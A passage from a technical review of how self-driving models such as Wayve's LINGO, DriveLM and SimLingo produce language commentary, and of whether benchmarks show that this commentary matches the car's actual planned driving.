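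LINGO-1's answers could therefore be right about the scene without revealing what Wayve's driving model responded to. Suppose a cyclist is waiting at a side road, but a Wayve car brakes because its driving model has mistaken a shadow for a kerb. Working from the same images, LINGO-1 would probably give the cyclist as the reason, since a human driver might well slow for one. Heaven reports that Wayve hoped asking its cars to explain their mistakes would uncover flaws faster than going through video and error reports. In this case, the explanation would lead an engineer to investigate how the car responds to cyclists instead of how it misread the shadow.

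LINGO-1's answers would be more useful as evidence about the driving if it shared image features with the driving model. Heaven describes LINGO-1 as a combination of Wayve's existing self-driving software and a large language model, but doesn't specify which parts of the software. If the features were shared and LINGO-1 kept missing pedestrians at night, the fault might lie in those features and also affect the driving. A correct answer would be weaker evidence, because the driving model might not use the same information.

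Heaven quotes three outside researchers. One had tried LINGO-1 and was impressed by its precise answers. The other two worried that the language model would make things up, and Kendall conceded that it was "certainly not perfect". Wayve later added a "show and tell" feature, which Autonomous Vehicle International describes as highlighting the objects of interest in the image. This helps with grounding, because viewers can see the mistake if the text mentions a cyclist but the feature highlights a postbox. However, the highlights mark what the text is about, whereas Kim and colleagues' attention penalty had at least tied the text to the regions their controller used.

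Besides the missing closed loop, The Decoder lists three limits that Wayve named: all the training data came from London and elsewhere in the UK, the model sometimes gave wrong answers, and video requires a language model to handle very long inputs.

### The driver's own account

To collect training data, Wayve had its expert drivers, some of them former driving instructors, talk aloud as they drove. They explained why they sped up or slowed down and which hazards they were aware of. They followed set protocols to keep the commentary uniform, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*.

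A driver's own commentary is better evidence about human driving than an observer's caption, because the driver knows whether she slowed for the van or to read a street name. She speaks during the drive, so she has little chance to cite something that came into view only later. A BDD-X worker could do so by scrolling through the video. The driver can also mention a pedestrian she is watching but hasn't reacted to, which an observer who labels only actions has little reason to record.

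The commentary isn't a perfect record, though. A driver who brakes late because her mind has wandered may not admit it while her employer is recording, and will give another reason because the protocol asks for one. Sudden braking may also be over before she finishes a sentence, so she describes it partly from memory.

The driver gives the commentary instead of an observer, so no one has to guess the driver's reasons. But as with BDD-X, the commentary explains a human's decisions, not those of a network trained to copy them.

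The training data that Wayve released to other researchers took more steps to produce. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes about 420,000 question-answer pairs on 28,000 four-second video clips. For the part about driving behaviour, the company's driving operators labelled moments when the car braked, turned or changed lanes. One label reads "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, then used the labels, logged speeds and object-detector output to write questions and answers. For the part about scenery, annotators captioned three half-hour drives second by second, and GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers.

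The word "should" in that label prescribes a manoeuvre instead of reporting one. A model trained on such labels learns to describe what a good driver should do, which is usually what the car did, except when the car made a mistake.

### How Lingo-Judge marks an answer

The LingoQA test set has 500 questions about 100 clips that the researchers kept out of training. Each question has two reference answers written by people. Some questions are only about what is visible, such as the number of cyclists, while others are about the current action and its justification.

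Marcu and colleagues wanted a grader that responds to meaning rather than to shared words. They fine-tuned a small language model, Lingo-Judge, on answers that people had marked as right or wrong. Given a question $q$, a reference answer $r_j$ and the model's answer $\hat{r}$, it estimates the probability $F$ that the model's answer is correct. The score for the question is the better of two comparisons:

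$$S = \max_{j \in \{0,1\}} F(q, r_j, \hat{r}).$$

Lingo-Judge fixes the worst fault of word-overlap metrics such as CIDEr, which can give a wrong answer a high score because it shares words with the reference. When a model answered that the lights were red and the reference said they were green, the answer received a very high CIDEr score of 329, but Lingo-Judge gave it a 5% chance of being correct. "There are no pedestrians crossing the road" scored only 23 on CIDEr against the reference "Zero pedestrians", while Lingo-Judge gave it a 96% chance. Across 17 sets of answers, two of them written by people, Lingo-Judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for CIDEr.

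Lingo-Judge does not receive the video or any driving action. Suppose a driving model writes that it is stopping for a red light but plans a trajectory straight through the junction. If the reference answer is "Stop, red light", the text gets full marks. If the model instead writes that it is accelerating, which is true of its plan, Lingo-Judge would probably mark it wrong. Marcu and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not test for driving decisions" and suggest adding action prediction to the benchmark in future. Their baseline model answers questions but produces no driving output to compare with its answers.

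In one of its errors, Lingo-Judge rejected an answer that the human annotators accepted. The question was about what the car was doing and why. The reference answer was that the car was turning left at a T-junction and then keeping its distance from cyclists. The model's answer was that it was decelerating to keep a safe distance from a cyclist. The annotators' decision was reasonable, since both answers can be true of the same four seconds. If a driving model had produced the second answer, nobody could tell from the text alone whether it had slowed for the cyclist or for the turn.

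The scores themselves also need some care.

| Model | Accepted by human raters | Accepted by Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| People, given the video | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| LingoQA baseline | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V, asked to be concise | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| LLaVA, asked to be concise | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Fuyu | 17.7% | 45.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned, given no images | not rated | 38.8% |

Fuyu, a general-purpose vision-language model, gave long and mostly wrong answers, and Lingo-Judge accepted more than twice as many of them as people did. Lingo-Judge is more reliable on short answers in the style of its training data, which is a reason to be cautious about using it on the long reasoning texts of newer driving models.

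The last row is the most relevant to commentary. A language model with no visual input still answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably, by learning which answers usually go with which questions. Marcu and colleagues treat this as the floor for the benchmark. They don't break it down by type of question, so the floor for justifications alone could be higher or lower. The reasons in BDD-X were predictable once the manoeuvre was known, so it would be surprising if a model without visual input did badly on justifications.

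These results probably also explain a figure that Kendall gave at the launch of LINGO-1. *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer* (Prakash, 2023) reports him saying that the model was about 60% as accurate as human performance and that this had doubled in a month. The interview doesn't define accuracy, but the figure is close to the LingoQA baseline's 60.8%. If Kendall meant a score of this kind, it measured how often LINGO-1 answered as a person would, not the share of the car's decisions that it explained correctly.

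Researchers still use the benchmark for what it measures. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) uses it, with Lingo-Judge as the main grader, to test a system that keeps written notes on what it has seen. But an August survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), argues that a driving VLA should be judged by whether its language leads to better plans, and that neither question-answering accuracy nor the quality of explanations is enough.

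### LINGO-2: one model for the path and the commentary

In LINGO-2, unlike LINGO-1, the model that drives the car also produces the commentary. A vision model turns the camera images into tokens. A language model takes these tokens, along with information such as the current speed and the route, and produces both a trajectory and commentary. A controller then carries out the trajectory. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* gives this outline, and Wayve's press release, *Driving with Language*, adds that the language model is autoregressive, meaning that it generates each piece of its output based on the pieces before it.

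For an autoregressive model, the order of the two outputs decides which can influence the other. IoT World Today mentions the trajectory first and the commentary second, and so does Wayve, but that may only be the order in which they chose to list them. Hu and colleagues list the outputs the other way round in their survey, as description and trajectory, which settles nothing either. If the path does come first, the model factors as

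$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\pi(z \mid a, o),$$

with $o$ the observation, $a$ the action and $z$ the text, as before. The text then cannot affect the path it accompanies. It could affect the next one, but only if the model keeps its earlier commentary as an input.

If a model generates its commentary after its planned path, the commentary can draw on that plan. LINGO-1 had no such access to a driving model's plan. But if the training text comes from human commentary, the model could learn to write "slowing for the pedestrian" from the image of the pedestrian, without using its own waypoints. One could test this by replacing the planned path with one that keeps a constant speed, holding the images fixed, and checking whether the commentary stops mentioning slowing. If the model generates the text first, one could instead edit the text and measure whether the path changes.

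### What Wayve claimed, and the evidence for it

Wayve said that tests of LINGO-2 on public roads and in Ghost Gym, its neural simulator, gave a "strong initial signal" of what it could achieve by aligning explanations with decisions. The company was expressing optimism about a line of research, not claiming that the explanations matched the decisions in any particular share of cases. Its press release contains no agreement rate, no intervention on the text or the path, and no count of mismatches. Wayve announced the model in that press release and a blog post. Hu and colleagues list a publication venue or preprint for nearly every other model in their table but leave that column blank for LINGO-2.

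On a demonstration drive in central London, LINGO-2 changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights, according to IoT World Today. This is evidence that the model could drive and comment at the same time, which was new on public roads, but it is weak evidence that the commentary matched the driving. If the commentary were wrong for 14% of manoeuvres, a random sample of 20 would still contain no mismatches about one time in twenty, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. A company's demonstration is not a random sample, and text and action would probably match for a manoeuvre like stopping at a red light even if neither influenced the other.

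Ghost Gym would have suited a proper test of whether the commentary matches the driving. In a simulator, unlike on a public road, an experimenter can return to the same moment, change the commentary or remove the pedestrian, and see how the model then drives.

Wayve also presents LINGO-2 as a model in which language helps to determine the driving as well as explain it, and suggests that passengers could use language to customise how the car drives. However, a car that pulls over when a passenger tells it to does not show that its driving depends on the model's own commentary. The model's explanation of why the car is slowing may still have no effect on the path.

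### Language at Wayve since 2024

Ingenia's mid-2025 profile, *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, describes LINGO as able to narrate its driving and answer questions, for the company's engineers at the time and eventually for passengers. It gives no measurement of whether the narration is correct. In September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced supervised passenger rides in London with Uber.

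The company's more substantial contribution on this question was its researchers' 2025 paper *SimLingo*. In it, Renz, Chen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on LingoQA, warned that a driving model's answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless training aligned its language with its actions.

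## DriveLM and SimLingo: from answering questions to acting on language, 2023–2025

LingoQA left action prediction for later. In the same month, December 2023, *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset whose questions lead up to a trajectory, along with a model that answers them and then plans. SimLingo, which followed in March 2025, aimed instead to make the trajectory change when the words change. Newer models have overtaken both, but researchers still test on them. For instance, Manalu and colleagues used DriveLM scenes in their 2026 interventions.

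### A graph of questions

In DriveLM, each question and its answer form a node in a graph. An arrow from one node to another means that the first answer should help with the second question. Perception questions come first and are about what is in the scene. Prediction questions are about what those objects may do next, and planning questions are about which actions would be safe for the car. The model then generates a behaviour, a sentence such as "The ego vehicle is going straight" with a remark about speed, and finally outputs the trajectory. Arrows can also link objects, so an answer about a pedestrian can help with a question about a nearby sedan.

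The behaviour is a meta-action that combines a speed with a degree of steering. Sima and colleagues compute the correct one from the recorded trajectory. They average the car's forward and sideways movement per time step and sort each average into one of five bins, which gives five speeds and five degrees of steering, or 25 possible behaviours.

The main version of the dataset covers 4,871 frames from nuScenes, a collection of real drives, with about 91 questions per frame. People wrote most of the answers and chose the frames, looking for moments when the car was about to change what it was doing, because on an uneventful stretch a model can predict the trajectory well by extending the car's recent motion. A second version uses the CARLA simulator, where a program generates all the questions and answers from the simulator's records.

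DriveLM's model, DriveLM-Agent, is a fine-tuned general-purpose vision-language model called BLIP-2. It works through the stages in order, and each new question arrives with earlier questions and answers pasted in as context. For the last stage, a separately fine-tuned copy of the network takes the image and the behaviour sentence and writes the trajectory as tokens. With $o$ for the image, $z$ for the answers, $b$ for the stated behaviour and $a$ for the trajectory, the model factors as

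$$\pi(a, b, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(b \mid z, o)\,\pi(a \mid b, o).$$

The answers can affect the trajectory only by changing the behaviour sentence. But the model receives the image at every stage, so it can ignore the text at each one.

Sima and colleagues follow the model through one nuScenes scene, from its first answers to its trajectory. The model lists what is in front of the car, including barriers and traffic cones, and reports that a vehicle there is parked. Asked which actions are safe, it answers that the car could brake gently, turn right or turn left. It then states that the car is going straight and driving slowly. The trajectory extends 8.4 metres ahead and drifts only half a metre sideways, which matches the stated behaviour. The planning answer fits less well and probably isn't what made the model go straight, since two of its three safe actions are turns. Sima and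 colleagues list it among the exceptions to the model's generally intuitive answers.

### Whether earlier answers help the trajectory

Sima and colleagues compared versions of the model that received different amounts of text. They trained every version on nuScenes and also tested it on 1,000 frames from Waymo's driving data, which come from different cameras. They measured planning error as average displacement error (ADE).

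| Text available to the model | Behaviour correct, nuScenes | ADE, nuScenes (m) | Behaviour correct, Waymo | ADE, Waymo (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.63 | – | 2.78 |
| Stated behaviour only | 61.5% | 1.39 | 35.7% | 2.76 |
| Behaviour, stated after the planning answers | 50.4% | 2.07 | 34.6% | 2.85 |
| Behaviour, stated after all earlier answers | 57.5% | 1.74 | 39.7% | 2.63 |
| Correct behaviour, supplied by the experimenters | – | – | 100% | 2.41 |

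On nuScenes, stating a behaviour first cuts the planning error by nearly half. This is reasonable evidence that the trajectory depends on the behaviour sentence. The training makes this likely, because the model receives the correct behaviour, which Sima and colleagues computed from the trajectory it has to reproduce. The sentence therefore contains information about that trajectory, so the model predicts better by using it.

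The earlier answers make both the stated behaviour and the trajectory worse on nuScenes. On Waymo they help slightly, mostly by improving the stated speed, which is correct in 54.3% of frames with all the answers and 43.9% without any. Sima and colleagues also added the questions a few at a time on nuScenes. The stated behaviour was correct in about 54 to 55% of frames with perception answers alone, and in 58.8% once an answer about each object's future state was added. Sima and colleagues credit the prediction and planning questions with this gain, but the stated behaviour was correct more often, in 61.5% of frames, with no answers at all.

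In an appendix, they add that improving the answers was difficult and had little effect on behaviour or motion. They suspect they asked the wrong questions.

The last row of the table comes close to an intervention, because the experimenters supplied the behaviour sentence themselves. The error fell from 2.78 metres without text to 2.41 with a sentence that was always correct. This modest improvement could mean either that the planner relied mainly on the image or that the 25 behaviours were too coarse to specify exactly where a car would be.

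A test with pedestrians gives clearer evidence that one piece of text can change another. DriveLM's CARLA training data contains no pedestrians. Sima and colleagues made a test set in which a pedestrian is always crossing and the correct behaviour is to stop. DriveLM-Agent stated the correct behaviour in 4.6% of these frames. When they added two questions at test time, whether a person was crossing and what the car should do, accuracy rose to 27.0%. With correct answers supplied for all the earlier questions, accuracy was 20.9% without the pedestrian questions and 92.4% with them.

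The second of those questions nearly gives away its answer, though. If the context already includes what to do about the pedestrian, the model only has to repeat it. The test also scores the stated behaviour rather than a trajectory, so it shows that the model's text depends on earlier text, but not that the car would brake. Sima and colleagues illustrate a failure in which the model detects the pedestrian in a frame but still states the wrong behaviour.

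### Separate scores for answers and motion

DriveLM scores each stage against a separate reference. For the perception, prediction and planning answers, the SPICE metric compares the objects and relations in the model's answer with those in the annotator's, and ChatGPT rates how close the two answers are from 0 to 100. The stated behaviour counts as correct if it matches the behaviour computed from the recorded drive. For the trajectory, DriveLM measures displacement errors and a collision rate.

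None of these scores compares the model's words with its own trajectory, although in DriveLM that comparison would have taken little extra work. The rule that classifies a recorded trajectory as one of 25 behaviours works equally well on a predicted trajectory. DriveLM could have applied it to the model's predicted trajectories and reported how often the result matched the behaviour the model had just stated.

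The question-answering benchmark that grew out of the dataset does not score motion, so a model can rank first without planning a trajectory. *LMAD* (2025), which presents a driving model, gives the benchmark's final score as a weighted average of accuracy on choice questions (0.2), the ChatGPT rating (0.4), word overlap (0.2) and a match on important objects (0.2).

### Answering without the image

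The simplest way to check whether high scores show that a model understands the scene is to take the scene away. Xie, Kong and colleagues, including Sima, did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025). They used DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions built from DriveLM, to test 12 vision-language models on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera), and on completely black images.

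Xie and colleagues found that about 79% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's future movement have the answer "going straight". A model that always picks this answer scores above 70%, and fine-tuning on such data makes a model more likely to do so. They therefore rebalanced the answers for DriveBench and removed questions that nobody could answer from a single frame.

The perception questions have three options, so guessing would get about 33% right.

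| Perception questions answered correctly | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of these six models did about as well with a black image as with a real one, while the other two needed the real image. The questions partly explain this, because they identify an object by its camera and its position in the frame. Someone who has never seen the picture can still guess how a car at the left edge of the front camera is probably moving. LLaVA-1.5 didn't even use the position, and answered "going ahead" however the image was damaged.

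On four-option questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. Both scores are about what guessing would give (25%), so removing the images could hardly lower its accuracy.

Planning questions have open-ended answers, which GPT-3.5 graded from 0 to 100 using a detailed rubric. GPT-4o scored 75.8 with images and 73.2 without. Without images, a version of DriveLM's own model dropped from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning and from 44.3 to 4.7 on prediction. So the model needed images to predict what other cars would do, but it could write acceptable advice for its own car without them, because advice such as keeping a safe distance is right almost everywhere. This is a problem for commentary, since passengers would read similar sentences, such as "slowing to keep a safe distance".

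Other benchmarks have the same weakness. On NuScenes-QA, a larger set of questions about the same drives, a baseline that receives only the question gets 53.4% right overall, according to *MMDrive* (2025). It scores 79.6% on whether something exists and 17.2% on how many there are. The newest audit, *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), covers six open-source models and again reports confident decisions without any visual input. It also reports that the models respond little when the weather in the scene changes. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, pairing each question with a version that lacks the necessary visual evidence. A model that answers the second version fails, even if its answer is correct.

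All these audits test grounding. They would catch a model that reports a red light from a black image, but a model that correctly reports a red light and then drives through it would still pass. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) included NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which does plan trajectories, but tested it through its question-answering interface. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out more generally that reasoning grounded in the image may still not influence the decision.

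### SimLingo's objection

Renz and colleagues had raised the red-light case in *SimLingo*. They argued that a model's understanding, if tested only through language, can be completely separate from its driving, so that the model reports a red light while its planned actions accelerate the car. In their view, the only causal evidence that a model understands the words is that its actions change when the words change. Renz was also one of DriveLM's two lead authors, so this was partly a criticism of her own earlier benchmark.

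The obvious remedy is to train on instructions paired with actions. One could take recorded drives, look at what the car did and write a matching instruction afterwards, such as "slow down" for a clip in which it brakes at a red light. Renz and colleagues explain why this teaches little. The expert brakes at every red light, so the image alone is enough to predict the braking. If $\ell$ is the instruction, then in such data

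$$p(a \mid o, \ell) \approx p(a \mid o),$$

and a model that ignores $\ell$ can fit the data about as well as one that follows it. Training gives it no reason to read the instruction.

To remedy this, SimLingo pairs the same image with several instructions and actions. If a car approaching the light at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 10 metres in the next two seconds. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared instead, it travels 24 metres. The training set contains both futures for the same image, one with the instruction "slow down" and the other with "speed up". A model can predict both correctly only if it uses the instruction. If it ignores the instruction, it makes the same prediction both times, and its errors average at least 7 metres because the two targets are 14 metres apart.

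### Action Dreaming, step by step

A recorded drive can show a car braking or accelerating at a given moment, but not both, so Renz and colleagues had to simulate the alternative. They called this method Action Dreaming.

SimLingo starts from a moment in a CARLA drive by a rule-based expert called PDM-lite, using the saved positions and speeds of the other road users. For the next ten time steps, those road users repeat what they did in the original drive, even if the car now does something different. A driver behind won't brake when the car stops suddenly, for example. Simulating futures this way takes little computation but makes them somewhat less realistic.

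The program then picks an alternative for the car to carry out:

- To go faster, it keeps the original steering and sets the throttle to a random value above 50%.
- To go slower, it releases the throttle and brakes.
- For a target speed, it picks any speed from 0 to 35 metres per second.
- For a lane change, it shifts the route into another lane, which may be a parking lane or even the pavement.
- For an object, it bends the route towards something nearby, such as a traffic cone or another vehicle, and sets the speed so that the car will reach it.

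A simple vehicle model turns these controls into a path. Renz and colleagues use a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel and ignores skidding. In its most basic form, a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$, speed $v$, acceleration $u$, steering angle $\delta$ and distance $L$ between its wheels moves over a short time $\Delta t$ by

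$$\Delta x = v\cos\theta\,\Delta t,\qquad \Delta y = v\sin\theta\,\Delta t,\qquad \Delta\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta\,\Delta t,\qquad \Delta v = u\,\Delta t.$$

Repeating this step gives a complete trajectory. The program checks whether the trajectory would hit any of the replayed traffic, then stores it with an instruction, a safety label and a sentence stating whether the car can carry out the instruction and, if not, why.

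Some of these instructions tell the car to crash, and it should not obey them when actually driving, so the prompt includes a flag. When the flag is on, the model should output the trajectory that the instruction describes, even a dangerous one, which is acceptable because no car executes it. When the flag is off, the model must decide whether the instruction is safe and reject it if not. Half of all training samples are the expert's real driving and half are dreamed futures. The flag is on in half of the dreamed futures.

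### How well SimLingo follows instructions

Renz and colleagues tested the model with the flag on, in a simulated town kept out of the Action Dreaming training data. For comparison, they trained a version whose only instructions were the simulator's ordinary route commands, such as "turn left".

| Instruction | Success without Action Dreaming | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Go faster | 56.5% | 92.5% |
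| Go slower | 22.6% | 84.9% |
| Reach a target speed | 19.4% | 86.8% |
| Change lane | 3.2% | 83.0% |
| Drive towards an object | 21.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 24.5% | 81.1% |

(The text of the paper gives the averages as 28.2% and 73.0%, but the figures above are the ones that follow from the categories.)

The model without this training still succeeded on more than half of the instructions to go faster, but it probably wasn't following them. A car that has just set off will speed up anyway, and the test counts that as a success. Lane changes are better evidence because a car rarely changes lane by coincidence, and their success rate rose from 3% to 83% with the training. In some examples SimLingo even plans to accelerate at a red light because the instruction says to, which shows that its plan can depend on the text even when the image conflicts with it.

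The rules for success are fairly generous. A lane change counts if the last point of the planned path is closer to the end of the dreamed path than to the end of the expert's. If those two endpoints were 3.5 metres apart, a plan that finished 1.8 metres to the side would pass, although the car would be straddling the line. The test is also open-loop, so the model only has to plan the manoeuvre once, without completing it.

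*Language2Drive* (2026) sets a harder test. It runs the model twice in closed loop with the same traffic and starting state, changing only the passenger's instruction, for instance from turning left to going straight on. To succeed in both runs, the model has to follow each instruction and carry out the manoeuvre, not only plan it.

### Commentary from the expert's own logic

SimLingo follows instructions and also writes commentary, by default before it plans, so the commentary is reasoning text in the sense used here. The commentary describes what the car should do about its route and speed, and why. Then, in one further pass through the network, the model outputs two sets of waypoints, one for the shape of the path and one for the timing.

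The commentary it learns from has an unusual source. Nobody watched the drives and guessed at reasons, as the BDD-X annotators had to. The expert is a program, and Renz and colleagues took the reasons from its calculations. For every vehicle, pedestrian, red light or stop sign on the path ahead, PDM-lite works out how fast the car could safely go, and then it adopts the lowest of these speeds:

$$v^{*} = \min_i v_i .$$

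Suppose the van in front limits the car to 6 metres per second and a pedestrian limits it to 2. The target speed is 2 because of the pedestrian; without her, it would have been 6. A template turns this into a phrase such as "due to the pedestrian crossing in front of you".

These labels are faithful to the expert in a way that human captions can't be, and some later training methods also take labels from a planner's internal record. But the labels aren't perfect. According to Sima and colleagues, PDM-lite runs a second check that forecasts everyone's movements and sets the target speed to zero if it expects a collision. When that check stops the car, the object that gave the lowest speed may not be the cause. The expert also reads positions directly from the simulator, whereas SimLingo has only a front camera and may have to learn to name things it can't see. Renz and colleagues avoid one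 such case by using a generic sentence when the car returns to its lane, because the obstacle is often out of view by then.

And as with human captions, the labels explain the expert's driving, not that of the network trained to copy it.

SimLingo's commentary scored 78.9 out of 100 when GPT-4o compared it with the labels, on a test set balanced so that rare answers count as much as common ones. InternVL2-1B, the general-purpose model SimLingo was built on, scored 15.0. The comparison favors SimLingo because only SimLingo had trained on commentary in this style. Like DriveLM's scores, the 78.9 measures how closely the commentary matches a reference. Renz and colleagues raised the red-light objection but did not report how often SimLingo's commentary agreed with its own waypoints.

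They did test whether writing commentary first improves the driving. On the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive, averaged over three training runs:

| SimLingo | Driving score | Routes completed without an infraction |
|---|---|---|
| With commentary before the action | 85.07 ± 0.95 | 67.27% ± 2.11 |
| Without commentary | 84.41 ± 1.76 | 64.84% ± 2.42 |

The second column differs by about five routes in 220, and Renz and colleagues say the improvement is not statistically significant. A version trained without the language tasks scored about the same, at 84.67.

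We can't conclude from the scores that the commentary has no effect on the action. A car might take a bend differently with commentary and still complete the route. Or the model might use the commentary when it is there and get the same information from the image when it isn't. The ablation does rule out a large improvement in driving from the commentary.

### From obeying instructions to following its own commentary

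SimLingo changes its plan when somebody tells it to slow down. Does it follow that when SimLingo itself writes "slow down", those words cause the car to slow?

The inference has some merit. One network handles both the instruction and the commentary, and both are among its inputs by the time it plans. Action Dreaming has also trained it to translate phrases like "slow down" into metres and seconds. It would be a little odd if that training affected how it responds to instructions but not to its own commentary.

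But the training treats the two kinds of text differently. The same image comes with several instructions and several actions, so the model has to read the instruction. With commentary, each image comes with one text and one action, both from the expert. At a red light, the commentary always says to stop and the expert always stops. Renz and colleagues had given this kind of pairing as the reason why instructions written afterwards teach little, and their argument applies equally to their own commentary. The model can learn to write the right sentence and plan the right trajectory from the image, without connecting the two.

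The flag is another reason for doubt, because it marks when an instruction overrides everything else. Commentary has no such signal, and with the flag off the model has learned to reject text that would be dangerous to follow in the scene. It could therefore have learned to follow text when the flag is on and rely on the image when it is off.

To show that SimLingo follows its own commentary, an experimenter would have to edit that commentary. At a clear junction where SimLingo writes "increase your speed", they could replace this with "come to a stop now" and let the model plan again. They could then use Action Dreaming's success rules to check whether the new plan follows the new text. They would also need to know how often the unedited plan would have passed the same rule, since cars often speed up without being told to.

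Renz and colleagues report no such test. *Commit2Drive* reviews earlier work and places SimLingo among the methods that measure or encourage consistency between language and action but do not guarantee it.

Even if the plan changed to match every such edit, that would show only that it depends on the manoeuvre named in the commentary. The stated reason, such as "due to the pedestrian", would need a separate test.

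## The finding that planning can ignore the reasoning, October 2025

SimLingo drives about equally well with and without its commentary, but that comparison alone doesn't show what its plans are based on. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training versions of a driving model that each lacked some part of the usual input or output. The model planned just as well without reasoning text, even when images were also removed. Its plans became much worse only when the researchers removed the car's speed, recent path and navigation. They have since revised the paper and added a test that edits the model's stated decision.

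### DriveMind, a dataset with removable inputs

The experiments use DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 samples that Song and colleagues built from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human drives. Each sample's input combines images taken at the same moment by eight cameras with text that gives the ego state, the car's positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a navigation target. Song and colleagues call the items in the text "priors". The priors contain nothing about pedestrians, traffic or lights, and each is a separate block, so the researchers can delete one without changing the rest.

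The output is reasoning text followed by a trajectory, which gives a position and velocity for every 0.2 seconds over the next three seconds. The text covers lanes, traffic lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, then ends with a driving decision. In one sample, the car is driving around what looks like a hotel drop-off loop at 3.7 metres per second. The text describes a gentle curve to the left, a silver sedan at the front right and a pedestrian well behind, neither of them a threat.

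GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote these analyses from the images and from nuPlan's records of where everything was. For the driving decision, it also received the path the human driver then took. The prompt instructed it to keep its tone "predictive" and not to reveal that it had been given this path. The decision is therefore a rationalisation, like one written by a BDD-X annotator who had scrolled ahead in the video.

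People reviewed 5,000 of the samples, checking among other things that the reasoning was consistent with the driver's path, and sent back only two. This is good evidence that the text fits the driving, but a fit is expected when the writer has already seen the path. The review provides little evidence about why the driver steered as she did. The reference answers also contain a linking sentence that presents the trajectory as based on the preceding analysis. A model trained on these answers will learn to write that sentence whether or not it bases its own trajectory on the analysis.

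### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Song and colleagues trained most versions by supervised fine-tuning. This means showing the model an input with a reference answer and adjusting its parameters so that the reference answer becomes more probable. With $x$ for the input, $z$ for the reasoning text and $a$ for the trajectory, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(a \mid z, x).$$

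The first term rewards the model for writing like GPT-4.1, and the second for planning like the human driver. The model can use $z$ to reduce the second term, but it doesn't need to if $x$ already determines the trajectory well enough.

They trained a few versions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It doesn't push the model towards a reference answer word by word. The model generates several answers to the same input, eight in this case, and a formula gives each answer a reward $R_i$. Training then makes the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

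$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

If four answers earned rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean would be 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so their advantages $A_i$ would be roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Further terms keep the model from changing too much at once. GRPO lets a model find its own wording, so one might hope it would discover reasoning that helps it plan.

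### Planning without reasoning and without images

The test set has 200 scenarios for each of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian to cross. The open-loop score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the plan matches the human driver's path. The closed-loop score penalises collisions, leaving the road and similar faults in a simulation where other road users don't react to the car. All results below are for a three-second horizon and models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

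| Reasoning text | Images | Priors | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Planning error, ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
| no | yes | all | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| no | no | all | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| yes | yes | ego state and navigation | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| yes | yes | navigation only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |
| yes | yes | none | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |

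The top three rows show the central finding. They differ by less than half a point, and the version without reasoning or images does marginally best in open loop. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern, scoring 92.22 in the full version and 93.03 without reasoning or images. In the hardest group of scenarios, the version without reasoning or images scored 91.53 and the full version 91.31, so the easy scenarios don't explain the result. In scenes where the car is waiting for a pedestrian to cross, the scores were 90.81 and 90.14 respectively, so the model didn't need to see the pedestrian.

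The errors in the last column also limit how far apart the plans can be. If one plan is on average 0.33 metres from the driver's path and another is 0.32 metres from it, the two plans are at most 0.65 metres apart on average. The full model's plans are therefore very close to those of a model that has neither the reasoning nor the images.

This is less mysterious once one considers how predictable three seconds of driving are. In the hotel sample, the car is moving forward at 3.71 metres per second and drifting slightly to the right, at 0.10. Its sideways velocity has been shifting to the left by about 0.39 metres per second every second. If it kept its forward speed and the sideways trend continued, after three seconds it would be 11.1 metres ahead and

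$$-0.10 \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.39 \times 3^2 \approx 1.5$$

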